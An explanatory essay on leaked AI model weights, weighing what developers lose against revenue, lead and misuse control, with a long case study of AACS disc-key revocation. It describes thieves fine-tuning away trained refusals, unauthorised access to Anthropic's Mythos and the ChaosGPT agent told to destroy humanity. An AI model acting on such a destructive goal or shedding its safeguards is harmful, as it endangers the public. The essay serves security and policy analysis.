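# Leaked AI model weights: what the developer loses and what it still controls

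## What a weight leak hands over and what it leaves behind

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers fit together, they are enough to run it. A weight leak occurs when someone gets a copy of the weights without the developer's permission. An outsider might steal the file, an employee might take it, or a partner allowed to hold it might pass it on. Leaks are a risk for closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models, which developers offer only through their own or licensed servers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, so after release the developer has no secret weights to protect.

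Few leaks of leading models are publicly known. The US research organisation RAND (2024) counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible because weights can leak without being stolen.

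### From training run to file

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple processing units. In its plainest form a layer takes in a list of numbers *x* and computes

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, one for each connection between units, and *b* is a list of other learned numbers called biases. (The word "weights" usually covers both.) The designers choose the activation function, *f*, which stays fixed. Training software runs examples through the layers, measures the error in the result, and adjusts *W* and *b* slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

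The first and most expensive stage is pre-training. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but doesn't yet behave like a finished product. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. This stage takes less computing power but much more human labour, and it is where the model learns to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

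When training ends, the model's weights stop changing and the developer saves them to a file. For a frontier model, one at or near the best of its time, the file takes up terabytes. To produce output, a process called inference, a language model splits the user's text into tokens (about four for every three words), turns them into numbers, and sends those through its layers. This produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The calculation uses neither the training data nor the developer's computers, so an exact copy of the file can do whatever the original model can do.

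Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it put inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The only other things it named that a thief needs are the model's architecture and computing power for inference, and the hardware for inference is a separate expense.

### What goes with the file

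The holder of a leaked file has the model as it was on the day someone copied it, with whatever abilities training had given it by then. If the thief took the finished product rather than the base model, the copy also includes the results of post-training.

A weight leak includes only some of the safeguards that limit what users can do with a model. Trained refusals are part of the weights and leak with them, while monitoring, account bans and filters that block harmful requests or answers belong to the surrounding system. Bengio and colleagues draw this distinction between model and system, giving GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had intentionally run Claude models without their cyber safeguards for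 evaluation, which suggests that it can detach at least some of those safeguards from the model.

Developers keep adding safeguards outside the model. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, described a system that automatically monitors for misuse even when the company has agreed not to retain any of a customer's data. Someone running a leaked copy on private machines bypasses such a system and has no account to ban. They can also fine-tune away the refusals trained into the weights. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give a company reason to deploy its models safely.

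Most of the architecture can also be worked out from the weight file, which is a list of tensors, or blocks of numbers with fixed dimensions. The forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* discusses what a stranger could learn from this list alone. The sizes and order of the tensors hint at what each layer does, the tensors often have descriptive names, and some file formats store architectural details outright. The file lacks the activation function, which is code rather than a learned number. If the designers used a standard one throughout, the holder can try the known candidates and keep whichever gives the best test results.

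Unusual designs are harder to reconstruct. One forum commenter guessed that working from a bare list of named tensors could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had built in. The commenter recalled that outsiders needed a fair amount of work to get Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, running properly even with a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. Both claims come from a forum, and the estimate's range is too wide to settle much. The thread was more confident that anyone who can steal the weights can very likely steal part of the code too. RAND reached a similar view when considering defense, because the architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know and that an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere. The architecture is therefore harder to keep secret than the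 weights, which is a problem for any developer relying on its secrecy to make stolen weights useless.

### What stays behind

A leaked weight file does not contain the training data or training code. Most open-weight releases also lack them, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source". Without them, whoever holds the weights can modify the model but cannot repeat the training run that produced it or build the next model the way the developer would. How much this protects the developer varies. RAND noted that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so the data is less exclusively theirs than the weights are. An intruder may also have copied the training code along with the weights.

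The developer also keeps the chips, software and staff needed to run a model for many users. The leaked file does not include the search tools, memory and other software that turn a model into a working agent, so whoever has the file must build or find replacements.

After a leak, the developer can keep changing its hosted model. It collects feedback, repairs faults, fine-tunes the model on new material and connects it to databases of recent facts. Whoever holds the leaked snapshot gets none of these updates and no technical support. The file also doesn't contain the developer's successor models, whether retrained from scratch or built on the same base.

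### Leaked access is a different event

News reports also use the word "leak" for unauthorized use of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited it to a small group of companies so that they could strengthen their security first. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

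Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then reportedly guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web recounted that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

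According to these accounts, the group could use a running model but never had the weights file. Anthropic or a partner still controlled the machine that handled each request, and could log the request, refuse it or close the account behind it. These controls help only once the developer knows whom to shut out. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group still had access two days after the first news report.

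Anthropic used the same power bluntly in June 2026. The US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it complied by disabling both for all customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The order was reportedly motivated in part by concern about unauthorised Chinese access, as Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Disabling the models would not have stopped a copy of the weights from running on somebody else's hardware.

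An intruder who loses access keeps the outputs collected up to then and can use them for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models. But distillation requires another model to train, and that model learns only from the outputs collected, whereas someone with the weights has the original model.

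### Why nobody can recall a copy

Bengio and colleagues state that once weights are available for public download, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Each copy is complete and can run without the developer's permission. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, and they consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A takedown does not stop a motivated person who saved the file earlier or finds it on another site.

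Faults in a leaked copy are also hard to fix. When the developer of a closed model finds a fault, such as a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, it changes the model or the filters on its servers, and every user gets the fix at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected file, but the people who hold the old one decide whether to install it. After a leak, the developer has no reason to send the thief corrections, and a thief who wants the model for harmful work has no reason to install stronger refusals.

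The review reached this finding about models that developers release on purpose. It treats stolen weights as posing similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations that a careful developer builds in before a release. The developer may be better off than after a public release if the thief keeps the file private, because a court or the police might reach a known holder. Even then, nobody could be sure that no second copy existed. Developers can mark weights with hidden patterns that help to identify a copy later, but making the marks survive changes to the model is an open problem, and identifying a copy does not by itself get it back.

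### Revenue, lead and control over misuse

What a developer may hope to keep after a leak comes under three heads, and they do not stand or fall together.

A developer's customers pay for more than the model. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written ahead of the company's stock market listing, put the annual recurring revenue of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code at $2.5 billion. The note attributed the tool's hold on large customers to its place in their development and compliance systems, and argued that open-weight models narrow the gap in test scores without replacing that integration and support. This is an investment analyst's judgement about rival models that anyone may lawfully use. A leaked copy would match the original's abilities more closely than those models do, but an ordinary company would have a hard time justifying the legal risk of using it.

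A developer's lead over rivals is the amount of time its best model is ahead of theirs. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones is usually measured by the capability lag, the number of months since the best closed model reached the level that the best open-weight model has now. A rival that obtains the weights gets that model without paying for the computing, gathering the data or developing the training methods, but it still has to produce the next model itself.

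Control over misuse is the developer's ability to prevent or stop harmful use of its model. One capable, ill-intentioned holder may be enough to cause harm, so the number of lost customers is irrelevant here. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Someone else with the same model could look for such flaws to exploit them. If the weights leaked to a criminal group, the developer might keep its sales and its lead but lose control over what that group does with the model. If they leaked to a competing laboratory, the lead might suffer most.

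How much of its revenue, lead and control over misuse does a developer keep after its model weights leak? And does a leaked copy, without updates, support or successor models, lose its value soon enough to matter?

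## Two views of how much a single leak matters

Researchers and security specialists disagree about how much a developer loses when one copy of its weights leaks. Some think it keeps most of what matters, because it still has the computing power, the staff and the next model. Others think one copy in the wrong hands is enough to cause a disaster, whatever the developer releases later. The two sides mostly agree on the facts about the file itself but disagree about what a thief would want it for and what it would cost to use.

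### Ord's argument from running costs

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes the most detailed case for worrying less in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He starts from a change in how models improve. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Late in 2024, unnamed employees of leading laboratories told reporters that scaling well beyond GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. OpenAI had just announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. o1 did better on a difficult mathematics benchmark when it used more computing power on each problem.

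Computing power spent this way goes on inference, and the user's side of the bill grows with it. Drawing on earlier research, Ord reckoned that ten times as much inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. That gave him a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

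By this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase in pre-training (1.4 orders of magnitude).

Now suppose that training stays at about the GPT-4 level while developers multiply inference by 100. Their products get much better, but someone has to pay for the extra computing with every answer. Stealing the file saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. By Ord's figure, that cost falls about fourfold a year as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. If it starts at the $78 million that RAND quoted for GPT-4, it falls to about $20 million after one year, $5 million after two and a little over $1 million after three. The thief also has to pay for inference, and running the model as heavily as people use leading models would cost far more than the developer spent on training it.

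Ord's appendix gives a rough equation for the computing that a model uses over its lifetime:

*C* ≈ *ND* + *P* + *dNI*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *P* the computing used in post-training, *d* the number of answers the model gives and *I* the number of tokens it generates for each. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord uses a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Because *N* appears in both large terms, running the model takes more computing than pre-training once *dI* exceeds *D*, which happens after ten billion answers. Commercial models apparently tend to pass that point. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the point comes after 100 million answers.

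The equation also shows that the argument doesn't cover every thief, because a thief can choose *d*. Ord points out that someone with a single question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before the running cost became significant compared with the cost of pre-training. A company serving millions of customers can't avoid heavy running costs, but a small group that needs a few thousand answers can get them for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

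Ord also says the conclusion depends on where developers spend the extra inference. They could spend it during training, by running a model at length and then teaching a new model to reach the same results directly. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. A neural network guided a search through possible moves, then was trained to predict the search's results, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, roughly that of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. If language models improve in this way, much of the gain ends up in the weights and leaks with them.

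Ord expected developers to do some of both. In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from letting models think for longer, so whoever runs the models bears the cost. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* closely follows his original argument but is more cautious, concluding that more inference at the point of use would only "somewhat reduce" the value of securing weights.

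His assumption that training has levelled off is open to challenge. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that training compute for frontier models is growing roughly fivefold a year. If that continues, each new model is likely to cost more to train than the last, so stealing the newest one would save a thief more every year, even though any particular stolen copy would still get cheaper to replace.

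### Prices, know-how and the history of Unix

Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which lists things an attacker might do with a frontier model's weights, also treats running costs as important. Banerjee dictated the list in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, so it contains quick judgements and no data. Two of its entries are actually reasons not to steal the weights.

Banerjee argues that a thief would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model. The example given is Russia, which has too few chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. A thief might do better with a model that its developer had not yet released, if it offered the best performance for the price. Banerjee expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model and winning on cost, but concedes in a footnote that bureaucracy could slow the developer down. Banerjee also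 doubts that a thief could sell the weights themselves to another state for $100 million or more. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, the buyer would gain little from the stolen model and would have the same trouble competing on price.

The other argument is that the file would teach a thief little about how to build models, because it shows little beyond the architecture. Banerjee acknowledges that a model could absorb its developer's secrets, either by training on internal documents or by continuing to learn while in use. A thief could then try to get the secrets by asking the model. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too, which makes the argument less reassuring for developers.

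The pricing argument assumes that the thief sells the model unchanged. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes how Chinese companies could instead distil a stolen American model into smaller ones that cost less to run, as DeepSeek did with its own R1, and then undercut the original developer. The piece doesn't estimate how good or how cheap these smaller models would be.

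Alec Muffett, a security engineer who started out in the 1980s, has a different reason for not guarding weights. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* responds to RAND's 2024 advice on how to protect them. He accepts that the advice is sound and says he would protect a company's personnel database that way, but he thinks it is useless for something as big as a frontier model.

Muffett's main precedent is Unix, an operating system that belonged to AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored these, and enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code. This went on from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free system whose code anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out or retreated into niches. Muffett sees AI moving the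 same way, but faster. Less than two years after the first public leak of a major technology firm's model, he writes, people were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers for fun. He advises developers to give their work away as openly as they can and stay ahead by innovating faster than everyone else.

Muffett and Ord both play down the importance of guarding weights, but they expect nearly opposite outcomes. In Ord's account, a leak does the developer little harm because the developer still controls scarce computing power. In Muffett's history of Unix, the owner of the secret code loses anyway, to a free rival rather than to the people who copied the code. That history suggests that a leak isn't what would destroy a closed developer's revenue, but it gives the developer little reason to think that revenue is safe. Unix is also a poor guide to misuse, because a bootleg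 operating system did not help anybody make a weapon.

### Nevo's reply: one copy is enough

Sella Nevo was the lead author of the advice that Muffett dismissed. He and his colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. They reasoned that the weights combine everything that is hard to get: computing power, data and improvements in method. A thief gets the finished model without having to reproduce it, which would require all three.

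RAND recommended guarding only models whose weights someone considers critical. One reason it gave for treating weights as critical is that the model's capabilities put the public at risk. RAND described the assessment of such risks as a nascent field in 2024.

In a 2024 podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models would limit the value of a stolen one. Nevo replied that it depends on what the attacker wants. He agreed that newer models are relevant if the worry is which countries will have the best models for economic progress, although a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. His greatest concern was that someone would use a model "to do something terrible". If tests show that a model can help with that, he said, he doesn't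 much care that the company has a more capable one a few months later.

The reply depends on the difference between relative and absolute ability. A rival company wants a model that is better than the competition's, so a stolen copy becomes less useful to it with every new release from the original developer. Someone trying to make a biological weapon only needs a model that is good enough for the job, and a copy that is good enough when stolen remains so even after the developer builds a better one.

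Nevo's argument applies only if the stolen model is already dangerous. He worried most about biological attacks, which he thought could kill more people than attacks using any other current technology. In 2024 he said language models were close to giving useful advice on such attacks, but that it was unclear whether they could make a major difference. He had less doubt that people would try to use models to cause harm. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had published ChaosGPT, an agent built on the model and instructed to try to destroy humanity. It did not get far and did not itself worry Nevo, but he cited it to show how quickly someone will use a new model for a destructive goal.

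If one copy is enough, a developer also has very little room for error. Nevo imagined a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each of them is trustworthy. The chance that none of them would steal the weights is then 0.98^50, or a little over a third. The 98% is invented and the calculation assumes the employees act independently, but it explains why he puts so much emphasis on reducing the number of people who can read the file.

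Nevo and Ord differ on running costs because they have different users in mind. Nevo called the computing needed for inference negligible, while Ord expected it to be the largest cost. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a million answers of a thousand tokens each cost $5,000, or $500,000 if each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens. A terrorist group might need a million answers or fewer. Only a large company or a state would need the ten billion answers in Ord's appendix, which at a thousand tokens each would cost $50 million, close to what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. RAND's price dates from 2024, and a thief without an efficient data centre might pay much more.

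### Where each side grants the other's point

Banerjee takes misuse seriously, and the list includes attackers who fine-tune away a model's refusals and then use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. The doubts about prices and know-how do not reduce that danger, because such attackers are not trying to sell anything or build a better model.

Banerjee also makes an exception for models that a developer uses internally but has not released. The example is an imaginary GPT-8 that speeds up OpenAI's AI research fivefold. A country that stole it could run it privately, speed up its own research by the same factor and perhaps overtake the leaders. The Cipher Brief considers unreleased models the main danger to American interests for much the same reason. This exception weakens the argument that the developer will keep its lead, because that argument assumes the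 thief cannot build the successor models, and a stolen model of this kind would help to build them. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model with no such effect on research may be less worth stealing.

Nevo has conceded that some research insights are, in certain respects, worth more strategically than any single model. He co-wrote the 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which reaches that conclusion by comparing stolen weights with stolen insights. Weights give a thief a capability they can use at once, while an insight, such as a better training method, can improve every later model the thief builds. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every language model it went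 on to train. This supports Banerjee's view that the weights file alone is a poor guide to making the next model, although a footnote says that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The report also stresses that an insight is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, takes a position between the two camps in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He expects most algorithmic secrets to get out whatever companies do, because a person can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two. He also accepts that strict security slows research, and that a company only a few months ahead of its rivals has little room for delay. But he thinks the weights of the most capable models are worth protecting, since they are too large to memorise and few employees need direct access to them. He answers the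 objection that DeepSeek matched o1 for a few million dollars by saying that the true cost was much higher, and that some models will always be worth guarding, whether because of their cost, their training data or the work they do.

RAND has become more ambitious about protecting weights, but only for some uses. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for facilities that could keep weights safe from the most capable states. It recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for general use.

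Some people who discount leaks do have an answer on misuse. Ord argues that if open-weight models need vast amounts of inference, they will do less to spread dangerous capabilities. This is plausible for harms that take a lot of computing, such as surveillance of a whole population, but less so for harms that take only a few good answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that open-weight models would pose only a limited threat of an AI takeover, even if companies got their own models under control, because the best closed models are about six months ahead. Such a lead could also protect people from a leaked model, but only if someone uses the stronger models for defence in time, since Nevo's terrorist needs to succeed only once.

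But the two camps are mostly discussing different losses. Ord, Banerjee and Muffett write mainly about revenue and the developer's lead, while Nevo writes mainly about control over misuse.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The hopeful view depends on the developer keeping control of its later releases. The film industry did something similar when it revoked leaked disc keys so that they would not open new discs. That is a good precedent only to the extent that a leaked model is like a leaked key.

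How much a leak matters also depends on how fast the stolen copy loses value. Ord's fourfold yearly fall is in the cost of training an equivalent model, while the capability lag is how long it takes before anyone can download an equivalent for free. Neither figure measures when a copy stops being dangerous, and in Nevo's view newer models elsewhere never make it safe.

Running costs are a third unknown. A large developer's price per token may be a poor guide to what a thief would pay for hardware and staff. The amount of inference a harmful task needs is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from the negligible amount Nevo describes to the enormous amount Ord describes.

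Banerjee and Ord mostly treat the stolen model as fixed, but Ord's own rule of thumb implies that outsiders can improve it. He calculates that a ten-thousandfold increase in inference might raise a model to the level of one trained with a thousand times as much computing power. Many techniques stop helping long before that, although he notes that laboratories are quickly finding better ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model are cheap enough for small teams to use on publicly available base models. A thief could apply the same methods to a stolen model.

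Finally, later versions may leak too, which would let the thief replace an ageing copy with a newer one. The developer's updates would then offer no protection. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance, because laboratories would tighten security after a theft, but adds that many chances would not be surprising, because security is hard.

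## What revoking leaked disc keys did and did not protect

In 2006, film studios started selling high-definition films on two rival kinds of disc, HD DVD and Blu-ray. They encrypted both with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Eight companies, including Intel, Sony and Disney, had developed AACS, and a licensing body called AACS LA administers it. Hackers had defeated the encryption on ordinary DVDs in 1999, and that system gave the studios no way to shut out a player whose keys had leaked. The designers of AACS expected leaks and planned to revoke leaked keys by changing new discs so that those keys would not open them.

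### From a player's keys to the film

The producer of a disc encrypts each film with a secret number called the title key, then stores the title key on the disc in encrypted form. Every licensed player has to be able to recover it, including models that do not exist yet, while a revoked player must fail. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), the technical specification, sets out how a player gets from its own keys to the film:

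1. The manufacturer installs a set of secret device keys, each 128 bits long, that AACS LA supplies.
2. The player reads a table on the disc, the media key block, and looks for an entry that applies to it.
3. Starting from the nearest of its device keys, the player applies a one-way function (one that nobody can feasibly run backwards) until it arrives at the processing key for that entry.
4. It uses the processing key to decrypt 16 bytes of data belonging to the entry. The result is the media key, which is the same for every player.
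5. The media key unlocks the title keys, and a title key decrypts the film.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explained on its blog that some of these keys are much more useful to an attacker than others. A title key decrypts one film, while a player's device keys decrypt every disc the player can play. A processing key works only on discs that have an entry for it, which might be only a few in a well-run system.

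### How a new disc shuts out a player

AACS LA arranges all possible players as the end points, or leaves, of a branching tree, with a key at every leaf and fork. A player's device keys let it calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its leaf to the root. So every player except the one at a given leaf can calculate that leaf's key.

This makes it easy to revoke a single player. AACS LA encrypts the media key with the key for that player's leaf, which every player except the revoked one can calculate.

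Revoking two players takes a few more entries. The cryptographer Hal Finney gave an example in a mailing-list post that appears in Financial Cryptography's *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007), in which the lines from players A and B meet at a fork C. One entry covers every player outside C's branch, another covers every player on A's side of C except A, and a third covers every player on B's side except B. This works because each branch has its own set of keys. The average is 1.28 encryptions per revocation, according to the specification, so revoking a thousand players would take about 20 kilobytes of key data on a disc that holds many gigabytes.

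None of this affects discs that people have already bought. A revoked player still plays them, and its leaked keys still open them.

The published numbers for the tree mostly agree. The specification gives each player a 31-bit number, which allows 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, leaves. It describes the method using one master tree, but Finney reported that AACS applied it only to the lowest 22 of the 31 levels. The nine levels above divide the players among 2^9 = 512 separate trees, each with room for 2^22, or about 4.2 million, players. A reader of the Princeton blog calculated that a player in such a tree needs 22 × 23 / 2 = 253 device keys, which fits the blog's figure of "a few hundred". According to the blog, each player could also calculate a few billion processing keys. That would be right for a single 31-level tree, but in a 22-level tree the number is about 17 million.

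Finney believed that each hardware player had its own leaf, while all copies of a software player shared one. If so, AACS LA could revoke a single hacked hardware player without affecting any others. Revoking a software player would cut off everyone who used it, but they could download a new version.

### One key for every disc on sale

The first attackers targeted title keys. By December 2006 they had cracked individual films, and websites soon began to collect the keys. Cracking each new film required someone who had the disc and could extract its key.

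On 11 February 2007, a Doom9 forum member using the name Arnezami extracted a processing key from a software player. The key worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. Users still needed a second number for each title, the volume ID, which ordinary software could not easily read from the disc. People had also found ways to get it, such as eavesdropping on the cable between a disc drive and a computer.

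Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) explained that one key was enough because all the discs listed the same 512 processing keys. Each player could calculate exactly one of the 512, and any one of them would decrypt the disc. Finney's account traces these keys to the time before AACS LA had revoked any player. AACS LA still needed an entry that every player in a tree could use, so it left one leaf in each tree empty and encrypted the media key with that leaf's key, as though revoking a player that did not exist.

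AACS LA could have used different sets of processing keys on different discs. Arnezami would then have had to extract and publish many keys, and each one would have given AACS LA more information about the hacked player. The single key Arnezami published narrowed the search only to one of 512 trees, or about 0.2% of all possible players. AACS also had a more powerful tracing feature, called sequence keys, but Princeton's researchers had not seen a disc that used it and could not explain why. One reader suggested that the software and procedures for producing discs were not ready.

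So the damage came partly from the way AACS LA ran the system. It didn't need the tracing features to find the source this time, because the hackers had discussed their methods openly and made little effort to hide which software they had used.

### The update of May 2007

If AACS LA had simply revoked the hacked programs, new discs would not have played for law-abiding customers. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) links to an AACS LA announcement, dated 6 April, that some software players had been reissued. AACS LA said it was expiring the affected programs' keys and that users could get new ones through an online update. Manufacturers would make sure customers updated before discs carrying the revocation reached the shops.

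New keys alone would not have helped for long, since the attackers could have extracted them with the same analysis. The manufacturers had to spend months restructuring the programs so that the attackers would have to start their analysis again. Studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. The licence also entitled player makers to ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys.

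The first discs that the leaked keys could not unlock were due on 22 May, 100 days after Arnezami's discovery. A few customers got copies early and confirmed that the old keys did not work on them. On 17 May, five days before the release, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to handle the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had blacklisted all the others. On 23 May, the day after the discs went on sale, somebody posted the new discs' processing key in a comment on Princeton's blog.

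AACS LA could find out which player SlySoft had hacked. One reader described a method: make a test disc that only half of all players can open, see whether AnyDVD opens it, and keep halving the group that remains. Even with 2.1 billion possible players, this takes only 31 discs. But then the ninety-day notice period would start again, and every disc in the shops could still be copied in the meantime. Princeton estimated that even without the notice period, AACS LA would need at least several weeks to make and ship new discs.

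Later versions of the media key block lasted for varying lengths of time. One that reached the shops on 6 April 2008 lasted five days, and its successor was broken on the day of its release that August. The next came out in early September 2008, and no processing key for it became public until March 2009, although SlySoft's customers may not have had to wait that long. At a hackers' congress in December 2007, a speaker from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had said SlySoft was breaking the blocks faster than AACS LA could update them, according to slides posted by CCC, the event's organiser.

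### Why AACS LA might not want to revoke

Revoking a player's keys could also expose older discs. Another post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series describes a hypothetical attacker who keeps a player's device keys private and publishes only the title keys of some films. If AACS LA identifies the player and revokes it, the attacker has no more reason to keep the device keys secret and can publish them, which opens every older disc. AACS LA therefore has to choose between protecting future films and protecting older ones whose title keys are not yet out. A clever attacker would publish title keys just slowly enough that revoking the player isn't worthwhile.

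Revoking a key also did not protect discs still in warehouses, because they already carried the old block. Metzger (2007) argued in *AACS and Processing Key* that attackers should therefore release their keys slowly. One key every two months would come to only sixty over a ten-year product life, but each would force the studios either to destroy their inventory or to sell discs that anyone could copy.

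Revocation was harder to use against hardware players. AACS LA could revoke one machine, but someone who had learned to extract its keys could buy another of the same model and do it again. Revoking the whole model would stop every owner from playing new discs on it. In *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, Finney thought that AACS LA would not do this lightly and that the manufacturer would probably have to give owners newer machines. He also doubted that attackers would be organised enough to keep replacing revoked players, because they were a loose group with different motives. According to the CCC slides, the designers had as a precaution given hardware and software players different kinds of keys, so keys from a hacked hardware player would not work with an ordinary computer drive.

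### Felten's model

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried to work out how much revocation was worth to the studios. His model, in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series, starts from the marginal value of protection, which is the revenue studios would get if nobody could defeat AACS minus the revenue they would get if AACS had no effect. This value could be negative, because encryption also puts off honest customers. Felten and his colleague Alex Halderman, for example, could not play their own HD DVDs on their computers because AACS did not accept the video cards. Felten assumed the value was positive, because otherwise a rational studio would sell its discs unencrypted.

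The model pits AACS LA against a single attacker who wants to destroy as much of this value as possible. Studios release discs at a steady rate. The value of protecting a disc is highest on its release and then declines exponentially, in proportion to

e^(−*t*/*L*)

where *t* is the disc's age and *L* is the time over which it earns most of its protected value. The attacker breaks a new player every *C* days on average, at random intervals. With each break, the attacker can wipe out the remaining protected value of every disc already released, but AACS LA then revokes the player and later discs are safe until the next break.

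Felten gave the solution without the working. The simplest case, in which the attacker uses every break at once, is short enough to do here. A disc that has been on sale for a time *T* when the next break arrives has already earned 1 − e^(−*T*/*L*) of its protected value. Because breaks arrive at random, the average wait from any disc's release to the next break is *C*, and the average of e^(−*T*/*L*) over all possible waits is *L*/(*C* + *L*). The share that the studios keep is therefore

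1 − *L*/(*C* + *L*) = *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If attackers break a player every 30 days and a disc earns most of its protected value in 120 days, the studios keep 30/(30 + 120), or 20%, of that value. To keep half, they would need players that take an average of 120 days to break.

The attacker can do slightly better by waiting. A break used immediately after a revocation exposes only the few discs released since, and AACS LA then revokes the player. Felten found that the best strategy is to hold each new break until a set period after the last revocation, then use it aggressively. With the same 30 and 120 days, and an attacker who never holds more than one break in reserve, the best period is about 25 days, which cuts the studios' share from 20% to about 18%. The simple formula is therefore a good approximation, which is how Felten presented it.

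He had no good data for either number. He guessed that *C* would be weeks and *L* would be months, which he called bad news for AACS. One reader looked at a DVD sales chart, saw that no title in the top ten had been there for more than five weeks, and put *L* at two or three weeks. With *L* at 21 days and *C* still at 30, the studios would keep 59%.

The events of May 2007 suggest that the model was too favorable to the studios in one way. In the model, AACS LA can revoke a player as soon as the attacker uses it, but the real process took about three months. An attacker who finds a break every 30 days on average has a 95% chance of finding at least one more during a 90-day notice period (1 − e^(−90/30)). The replacement would nearly always be ready before the revocation took effect, as SlySoft's was.

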